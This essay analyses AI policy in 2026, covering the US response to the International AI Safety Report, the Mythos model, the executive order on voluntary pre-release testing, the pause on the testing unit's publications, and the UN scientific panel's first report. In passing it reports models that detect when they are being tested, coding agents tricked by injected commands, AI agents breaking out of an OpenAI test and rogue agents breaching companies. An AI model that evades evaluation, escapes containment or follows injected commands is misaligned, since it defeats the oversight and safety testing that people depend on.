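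The lack of American support had little practical effect, because the experts had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). American support would have added prestige but not changed the text. Bengio still wanted it because, he said, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

The reason for the refusal remains unknown. Officials may have objected to something in the text, and the rules allow a panel member to record an objection in a note of dissent, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024. A note would have shown readers which finding was in dispute and let Bengio's team respond, but it would also have implied that Washington accepted the rest.

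The 2026 edition had moved towards the administration's preferences in some ways, since it no longer covered bias or environmental damage. But it still covered loss of control, and the Americans had reportedly wanted no mention of existential risk in Paris.

The refusal may instead have had little to do with the text. The 2025 edition had appeared nine days after Trump took office, too soon for his officials to have had much say, so this was the first edition they could really choose whether to back. They may simply have been leaving another international project, as the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Their actions at the AI summit in Delhi less than three weeks later make that explanation less convincing.

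### Delhi: a speech against global governance and a signature

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that JD Vance had sought in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He then said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The official summary, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), offers "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, achieved with American technology.

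Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, inferred from the speech that the United States would not sign the summit's declaration, but the United States signed the next day. Eighty-six countries, including China, and two international organisations endorsed the text, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). MeriTalk lists Iran and Russia among the signatories as well. Brookings gives a slightly higher total, probably because some governments signed late.

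The declaration the United States signed calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust", but contains only voluntary initiatives, with no concrete commitments. Its seven headings include access to AI resources, economic growth and science. The text was not obviously more American than the one Vance's delegation had refused in Paris. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft that begins with a Sanskrit motto about welfare for all and says that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits with humanity. Washington may have signed partly to please the host. Fortune (2026) reports that India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit.

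So the administration was willing to join a multilateral statement on AI, alongside rivals, in the same month that it declined to back the report. This may be because a declaration of shared aims does not commit a government to any view of how dangerous AI is, whereas backing an assessment suggests that it accepts the panel's account. That can be awkward later, as British ministers found when Michael Birtwistle cited "their own" report against them. American critics cannot cite the 2026 edition as their government's own, because the administration did not back it.

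Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity", according to Brookings, and said that the administration was working with Congress on a national framework. He objected to rules made abroad, and the administration was also trying to stop American states from making their own. That left room for the federal government to act.

### Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could, when asked, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. These are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed. The model could also chain several flaws into one attack. Anthropic withheld it from the public but, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, gave access to selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could look for weaknesses before attackers did.

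The announcement reached people who had not been much involved in AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had rarely taken part in day-to-day AI policy. She was receptive to Bessent's worries about the financial sector and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

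The government and Anthropic had to reopen contact because they were in a dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Officials were soon looking for a way around their own ban so that agencies could use Mythos. OpenAI then released a model that matched Mythos, which made the problem harder to dismiss as one company's publicity.

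On 4 May, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order on vetting new models. The next day the Commerce Department announced that its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). CAISI had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the government was studying a process in which companies would release AI models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026)).

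The comparison was remarkable because American drug companies cannot sell a new medicine without the Food and Drug Administration's approval. Within four weeks, nothing as strict as that requirement remained.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May at a ceremony with the heads of leading technology companies. He postponed the signing hours beforehand, CyberScoop reported. The draft would have given federal agencies up to 90 days to examine a new model. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Some of his advisers and several technology executives had also objected to the length of the review.

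He signed a revised version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. CSIS reads this as before release even to other trusted partners, which matters for a model like Mythos that a few companies get first. The order also told agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities, and to decide how capable a model must be to fall under the scheme. It put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. One clause rules out reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licences or permits.

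David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, played a large part in the final version, even though he had left that job earlier in the year for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites one unnamed source familiar with the talks, who said that Sacks secured the 30-day window, the voluntary design and the limit to advanced models. The source also said that he and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause against licensing. According to CSIS, the earlier draft was already voluntary and the main change was the cut from 90 days to 30, so Sacks seems to have kept the scheme voluntary when colleagues wanted it to go further.

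Was the cut reasonable? Let *f*(*t*) be the chance that a review of *t* days leads someone to prevent a loss *L*, and let *c* be the cost of each day's delay. The longer review is better if

[*f*(90) − *f*(30)] × *L* > 60 × *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that each day of delay does 1 unit of harm and the loss would be 10,000 units. If sixty more days of review raise the chance of preventing that loss from 2% to 3%, they prevent 100 units of expected loss and do 60 units of harm, so the longer review is better. If they raise it only to 2.5%, they prevent 50 units, and Sacks was right. Sacks could also have argued that companies can decline a voluntary review, so a short one that most accept may catch more problems than a long one that most refuse. But a short review needs testers who can work quickly. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) puts CAISI's full-time staff at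 only 20 to 30 and notes that the government's main civilian cyber security agency had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200.

Settling the question would require knowing what testers find in 30 days and what they miss, but those results are classified under the order.

Trade groups welcomed the outcome. The Business Software Alliance praised a "voluntary and phased approach", and the Information Technology Industry Council said that the United States leads when it uses voluntary frameworks instead of regulation, according to CIO Dive. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a course correction that could not undo years wasted on dismantling the country's cyber defences. None of these statements refers to an expert report.

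### Did a demonstration do what a report could not?

The sequence of events supports the claim. The February report found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI in cyber operations. American officials had seen it in draft, but policy did not visibly change. Mythos appeared in April, and an order followed within two months. CSIS writes that the order "has its roots" in Mythos. *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, says the limited release "set off alarm bells" in Washington. Hassett named Mythos as the reason for a new system.

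It is also fairly easy to see why a demonstration would work better. Mythos came close to meeting Carol Weiss's conditions for direct use. Officials had to decide quickly who should have the model and what banks should do about it, and Bessent had the authority and a constituency that wanted protection. Doubters could ask for access and watch the model find flaws, whereas checking a sentence in a 200-page survey requires reading the footnotes.

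Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), however, draws on two sources who knew of a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI systems that federal, state and local governments use. Both said the plan was fairly far along, and one said it had been in the works before Mythos. People sometimes cite this as an official's admission that the whole testing policy predated the model, but Axios does not identify the source as an official, and the plan concerned the government's own purchases rather than a review of every powerful model before release. The article still shows that some officials wanted more testing.

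CAISI's history is stronger evidence of continuity. The unit began in November 2023 as President Biden's AI Safety Institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security, but he also said that it would check that AI systems met national security standards (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its renegotiated agreements reflected Lutnick's directions and Trump's July 2025 AI action plan. So testing had continued quietly while the administration talked in public as if safety were a distraction.

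The German Marshall Fund analysis attributes the shift to "the midterms and Mythos." Polls showed nearly twice as many voters with negative views of AI as with positive ones, and a faction of Trump's supporters around Steve Bannon was urging the president to vet models. This political pressure cannot be credited to a report either, but it means the model's arrival was not the only thing that changed in the spring.

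Analysts also disagreed about how much policy had moved. CSIS concluded that concern over Mythos had done "very little" to change the administration's overall approach, since the scheme was voluntary and most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. The German Marshall Fund saw a "small but meaningful shift", because the White House now accepted that government had a part in making AI secure. The two organizations were using different baselines. The order was weak compared with Hassett's idea of drug-style approval or Biden's requirement that developers hand over safety test results, but it was a real concession compared with Vance's remark about "hand-wringing". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* also contrasts the order with Vance's remark.

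Mythos probably explains the order's timing and emphasis on hacking better than it explains the existence of testing. Neither Mythos nor the report led the administration to require anything of developers.

Demonstrations also tend to move policy only on the danger that people have seen. The 2026 edition lists eight emerging risks, and the order's classified tests cover one of them, the ability to attack computer systems. Biological weapons and loss of control got no comparable mechanism in June, and nobody can safely stage a demonstration like Mythos for an engineered pandemic.

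Mythos was also a lucky case of the evidence dilemma, in which governments usually fear that firm evidence of a danger will arrive together with the harm. Here the evidence came first, because the developer noticed what the model could do and held it back. A less careful company might have released the same model, leaving officials to learn of its abilities from attacks. A government that waits for demonstrations is relying on the next developer to behave as Anthropic did, and developers, unlike Bengio's panel, have products to sell. CSIS similarly complains that the limited releases by Anthropic and OpenAI showed companies, rather than the federal government, shaping the national debate.

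Comparing reports with demonstrations is therefore a bit unfair to reports, which are useful because they cover dangers that no one has demonstrated yet. At the launch, Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), which implies that earlier editions had described them before there was much evidence of them.

### The testing unit stops publishing

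A week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. His article of 9 June, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. The pause came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

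In its statement to the Journal, the White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort". Later events support the story. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios to ask that CAISI be free to publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the wider effort to secure critical systems and praised the expertise of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service that helps to run the classified tests, but he thought that open findings helped American researchers and companies (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

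Budd gave two examples of useful publications, both about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One appeared in September 2025 and found security weaknesses, and the other, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the two that Budd, a friendly senator, singled out give some indication of what it had been making public. Publishing them was good for American companies as well as for science. A report on the weaknesses of an American model would have been a harder test of CAISI's independence.

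On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework that the order called for, but it did not release the document or the measures it would use, or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The document was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

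The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in mid-September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed the policy only "very partly". He also called the policy a framework for deciding which models companies can release. That goes beyond the order, which gives the government no power to block a release, although a company might hesitate to ignore a warning from the NSA. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the group.

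In April the administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his becoming director of CAISI. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason, according to Collins's *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). At the end of September Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026)), and the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By 12 October the White House planned to bring in three of the unit's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit six months earlier.

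On 8 November the Associated Press found that the unit was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the AP article, puts the unit's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more money and attention, and both could happen.

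### Evidence that only insiders can cite

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. Publishing that a model can break a particular piece of software shows attackers which model to use and what to ask it. California's expert panel made a similar distinction in 2025 between telling the public and telling the government. By that reasoning, the classified tests are sound policy, and companies may be franker with officials who promise not to publish.

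This reasoning does not require a complete halt. CAISI could publish its methods, broad scores, or results for older models whose flaws have since been fixed. It had published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models, and no one in the administration complained publicly that they helped attackers. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" allows such a compromise.

For people who argue about AI policy, the loss is easy to calculate. Take again the skeptic who puts the chance that some harm is real at 20%, and whom a silent year under reporting rules would bring down to about 5%. When the government tests and publishes nothing, the skeptic would hear the same silence whether the harm is real or not, so the figure stays at

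(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 20%.

Officials with access to the results may have revised their estimates to 5%, or to 90%, but everyone else's are unchanged. A model's release after review gives little reassurance, since the review is voluntary and the government cannot stop a release.

Secrecy also means that only people with access to the test results can quote them. Selective quotation from a published evaluation is a minor problem, because an opponent can read the rest. If a minister or a company says that secret federal tests found nothing alarming, outsiders cannot check what else the tests found. A skeptic can say that the lack of published warnings shows there is little to warn about, and a safety advocate can say that the secrecy shows the results must be frightening. Neither has any evidence, and for now neither can be proved wrong.

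The loss will also affect consensus reports, because Bengio's panel depends largely on what others publish. On biological weapons, the panel already had to rely heavily on the companies' own tests. CAISI had agreements to test models from most of the major AI developers before release, so it was one of the few bodies that could have checked those tests. Without published findings from CAISI, the next edition will depend more on the companies, and critics will have stronger grounds for saying so.

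By the autumn, Trump was asking leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration had not said how it would monitor them. In November the White House said he had also commissioned a report on the risks of AI from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks had joined. Officials who would not read a report backed by thirty foreign governments might read an American one. Its value as evidence will depend partly on whether the council can see CAISI's results, and on how much of what it learns the White House lets it publish.

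## The United Nations panel of 2026 and how its first report was received

On 1 July 2026, a United Nations panel released an assessment of AI for all governments, weeks after the White House reportedly told its testing unit to stop publishing. The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

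### A panel that every state agreed to create

According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 by consensus, so no state forced a vote on the panel's creation and mandate. The Assembly had to approve the members separately. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, submitted 40 names for its approval in February 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

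The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They include computer scientists, doctors, economists and a philosopher, and they serve for three years. The resolution limits them to non-military AI and calls for an annual report, with shorter briefs in between. Their work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

Governments discuss policy in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At the launch, Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise the panel and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to a UN transcript. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary.

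As with the International AI Safety Report, experts control the text of the UN report and no government approves it. The UN report differs politically, though, because a government that ignores it is ignoring a body it helped to create.

Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and parts of it look rushed. The executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The chapter on the economy, which is worth checking before quoting that figure, gives roughly 60%, measured from 1940 and only for the United States.

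### Seven domains

The table gives two findings from each of the report's seven domains, one that a supporter of faster adoption might quote and one that a supporter of tighter control might.

| Domain | For faster adoption | For tighter control |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 | Models are learning to detect when someone is testing them |
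| Science, health, education, agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness | Pupils in Türkiye who used an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but underperformed later |
| Economy | Some forecasts put GDP 5–7% higher after ten years | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% in relative terms |
| Security, systems, environment | Firefox's developers went from 20–30 security fixes a month to 423 with the help of advanced models | Attackers tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
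| Human rights, information, democracy | AI creates "significant opportunities" | False claims by chatbots persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy, child safety | Chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact | Studies of chatbots used for mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions |
| Governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist | They are fragmented and rarely measure real-world effects |

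Most of these findings depend on particular conditions. The Indian screening programme worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it found. In the Turkish trial, a tutoring system that gave guided hints avoided most of the damage. Danish data show almost no effect of AI on employment, so the American figure may depend on American institutions.

The balance also varies between domains. The chapter on health and education is mostly good news with conditions, while the chapter on democracy mentions opportunities but gives no concrete example of them.

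Because the UN panel's report also covers the benefits of AI, it gives each camp more to quote. In Paris, JD Vance talked about opportunity, which the International AI Safety Report leaves out. A speaker making his argument today could cite the UN's scientific panel. An opponent of new laws could quote the statement that "most instruments needed already exist" and omit the finding that those instruments are fragmented. An advocate of new rules could quote the panel's view that AI agents, which act with little human oversight, are "a step change that demands action". The panel mainly calls for better standards, preparedness and oversight, and does not call for a pause.

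The panel also calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" but says that developers who release weights have almost no ability to prevent misuse. It rates closed-model developers' ability to prevent misuse as the maximum available "but currently insufficient".

The panel says that AI is progressively lowering the expertise required for biological and chemical weapons, and that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Opposing camps will probably quote different halves of that sentence.

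The panel also changed the evidence dilemma, which it takes from the International AI Safety Report. The UN summary says that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time it exists it may be too late to act. A later chapter adds that acting now means acting with "insufficient scientific grounding". Neither passage includes Bengio's other warning, that early rules may prove ineffective. In terms of the earlier inequality, *p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, the summary keeps *p*, the chance that harm comes before the evidence, and drops *e*, the chance that a rule works. Elsewhere, the panel acknowledges that evidence about whether governance instruments work "remains thin". Ressa mentioned both risks at the launch, where she said that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also when it acts without it.

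### What Guterres took from it

Guterres introduced the report on 1 July, saying "We can no longer say we did not know." He drew "a single lesson", that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He told governments not to wait, then left before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the panel's independence.

The Secretary-General drew this lesson himself. The panel documents that a few companies and countries dominate AI and that governance lags behind it, but it does not set governments a timetable. His citation is strategic but fair, since giving political direction is part of a Secretary-General's job. But "we did not know" also suggests that the science is more complete than the panel says. The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the environment.

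Five days later Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where all 193 member states had a seat. He told delegates that "the science carries three warnings", about speed, power and truth (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The warnings about power and truth match the panel's report closely. On speed, he said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. The report includes the 15-year figure but not the two-year one.

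He also talked about benefits, such as faster cancer scans, tireless tutors and better forecasts for small farmers. The panel devotes a chapter to these uses, but he credited only the warnings to science. A delegate who had not read the report would have thought it much gloomier than it is.

He then set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Some of his proposals predated the report. He had launched an initiative on AI's environmental footprint two weeks earlier, and the panel already mentions his proposed Global Fund for AI, saying that it "may help". He did not present the report as the reason for the fund, so this was not quite a legitimating use. The mention is more awkward for the panel, because it gave mild support to a project of the official who had nominated its members. The panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between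 states, scientists and AI companies. That may be right, but the judgment is less persuasive coming from a UN panel.

### Access, safety and who was in the room

More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the Geneva meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Bengio had noticed the same concern among governments in June, when member states asked him and Ressa many questions about the AI divide and sovereignty at a meeting with the General Assembly.

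Developing countries can cite many of the panel's findings. The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. It also reports that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

But the panel does not support treating access as an alternative to safety. It finds that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. In one test of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides". A government that can test models in its own languages gains both capacity and safety, so the split in the submissions is partly a difference in wording. Some conflict remains, because money spent on computing power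 cannot be spent on testing.

The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and AI that preserves liberty. In February the same administration had declined to back the International AI Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues mention no comment by her on the panel's findings, so the American approach seems to have been the one Vance took in Paris. The panel's two American members serve as individuals, so their agreement to the text does not commit the US government. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, by contrast, argued for a credible and independent scientific baseline.

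China's most visible step that month was to set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At a conference in Shanghai in mid-July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. State media had covered the panel's report neutrally, with China Daily (2026) describing it as a shared evidence base for member states. China can therefore accept the UN's science while promoting another forum for policy, which is easier because the panel and the dialogue are separate.

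Companies mostly appeared elsewhere, including on a commission of about 44 people that the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch on 2 July. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This fits the panel's concern about unequal access, although the panel warns that access alone does not bring benefits. The priority does not address the panel's finding least comfortable for developers, that assurance about the safety of their models "largely depends on developer goodwill".

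Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, drew a more practical message from Geneva in September, writing that the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks "is already in our hands". Some participants at the Brookings meeting were less confident. They found the discussion in Geneva abstract and the path forward unclear, partly because the UN was about to change its leadership.

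### "Ownership is this report's boogeyman"

The sharpest criticism came from campaigners who accepted the evidence. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the report a "citation collage" and asked why such a well-referenced text was "so toothless". The foundation mainly objected that the panel documents how much of the industry belongs to a few firms, then describes the result as a "divide" between countries, which training and literacy programmes might narrow. The foundation thinks the divide that matters is between the people who own AI and everyone else.

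The foundation made the same argument about chatbots. The panel links flattering, engagement-driven systems to deaths and recommends better safeguards and incentives, but it does not say that the profit motive will keep causing the harm. The foundation wants the panel to name ownership and the companies' business model as its central finding.

Part of this criticism is unfair, because the panel does discuss ownership, although often as a question for further study. It says that market concentration lets firms charge "significant rents", warns of regulatory capture, and asks "who owns the stack" and who captures the surplus. In its section on how AI can erode a shared reality, it says that governance should address the economic infrastructure that makes disinformation profitable.

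The foundation has a stronger case on remedies. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it can still choose which options to list, and its choice is not neutral. It lists investment, standards, literacy and impact assessments far more often than measures that would take power away from companies. However, the foundation's conclusion that the profit incentive must go requires a judgment about economic systems that 40 people from 37 countries were never likely to share. The foundation quotes the panel's figures accurately, including the 91% of notable models that come from the private sector, and it can make its argument without the panel's endorsement.

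Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press on 8 July that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

### The headlines

The panel defines its "balanced" approach as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism", which does not commit it to giving benefits and risks equal space. In its summary, the panel calls the potential benefits "enormous" and the risks "considerable", and says that catastrophic outcomes are possible if risk management keeps falling behind. The summary's most frequent theme is that benefits depend on skills, institutions and rules.

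Editors chose different parts of this:

- The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, from Hong Kong, gives both sides.
- Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, from a Nigerian press freedom group, gives the condition.
- Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), which republishes the UN's own news service, gives Guterres's slogan.
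- Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), from the same service four days later, gives the worst case.

The Nigerian headline is probably the most faithful, since it conveys the reasoning as well as the presence of two sides. The UN itself published the gloomiest headline. Its web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also announces a "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's 40 members do make that point, but their summary does not single out any warning as central.

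### Bengio's two roles

On 23 September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that the dangers of AI are "real and imminent", though he added that the future remains uncertain and debated (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He asked for licensing of frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe before anyone trains or deploys it. Critics can reasonably ask whether someone who advocates these policies should lead a panel that is supposed to advocate none. Two days earlier the panel had published a brief on AI agents that broke out of an OpenAI test, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

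One reply is that members serve in their personal capacity. Guterres (2026), in *AI panel races against time*, told them in March that this independence, along with safeguards against conflicts of interest, would keep their advice impartial. Independence protects the panel from pressure by governments and employers, but it does not address the objection, which is about members' own convictions.

The joint text is a better reply. Bengio is one of 40 members, and the others include people from China, Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States. Ressa said that such a group does not "drift toward the most alarming claim", and she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She also described it as the minimum that everyone agreed on, which is slightly overstated because, according to the disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and members need not endorse every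 point. It does not identify the disputed points or who disputes them, whereas Ireland's nominee put his objections to Bengio's 2024 report on the record.

Bengio did not invoke the panel in his speech, and at the launch he had said openly that he and Ressa were active in policy discussions outside it. The UN was less careful to separate the two roles in its publicity. Its press release quoted Ressa, as co-chair, saying that the risks "to our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026), while the joint text goes no further than "catastrophic outcomes". The collective process therefore answers the objection fairly well for the findings, but less well for the emphasis, because the co-chairs do most of the talking.

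Whatever his opinions, Bengio's two roles make the UN panel's report less independent of the International AI Safety Report, which it cites on the evidence dilemma, the reliance on developers' goodwill and the dangers of open models. Participants in the Brookings meeting saw views on AI risk converging, partly because of these two reports, but the reports' agreement is weaker evidence where one is citing the other.

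Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and thinks a good panel is four times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. After one panel makes the claim, the reader should put the chance at

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 50%.

A second panel that reached the claim independently would raise this to

(0.2 × 16) / (0.2 × 16 + 0.8) = 80%.

If the second panel only repeated the first, the figure should stay at 50%. The UN report probably falls somewhere between repetition and independent confirmation, since its members could have rejected what they borrowed. A speaker who says that two international panels have confirmed a finding should check the second panel's footnotes.

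### Barbados

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, urged states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted it within a year.

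The summit brought together the two priorities that had divided the submissions before Geneva. Participants proposed shared regional pools of computing power and an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should buy a foreign model only if it could cut it off in an emergency. Emmanuel Macron, whose own summit had left out the International AI Safety Report, sent a video promoting a "Paris Call for AI Security" and suggested making its principles a condition of market access. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that in some ways AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that it also needed to spread faster in the global South.

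Guterres does not seem to have based his call on the July report. Xinhua and allAfrica report that he pointed to alarm among AI developers themselves, outages and cyberattacks that had exposed weak systems, and AI behaving in ways its makers had not always anticipated. He did cite a brief the panel had released the day before, which highlights the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, but he used it to argue for building capacity.

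Several parts of the framework nevertheless address gaps that the panel described in July, including the lack of independent evaluation and common testing standards. The report may have shaped the proposal without being credited, a kind of influence Carol Weiss called enlightenment. Or Guterres may have asked for the same things anyway, since he had called for common baselines and evaluation methods in Geneva on the morning the panel presented its findings.

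The developers' warnings were appealing to cite because a company that warns about its own product is hard to accuse of hostility to the industry. But Bengio had acknowledged in the Security Council that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt. The panel's findings are less open to that suspicion, and every member state had agreed to ask for them. The panel's first full annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year that Guterres gave governments to agree on a framework.
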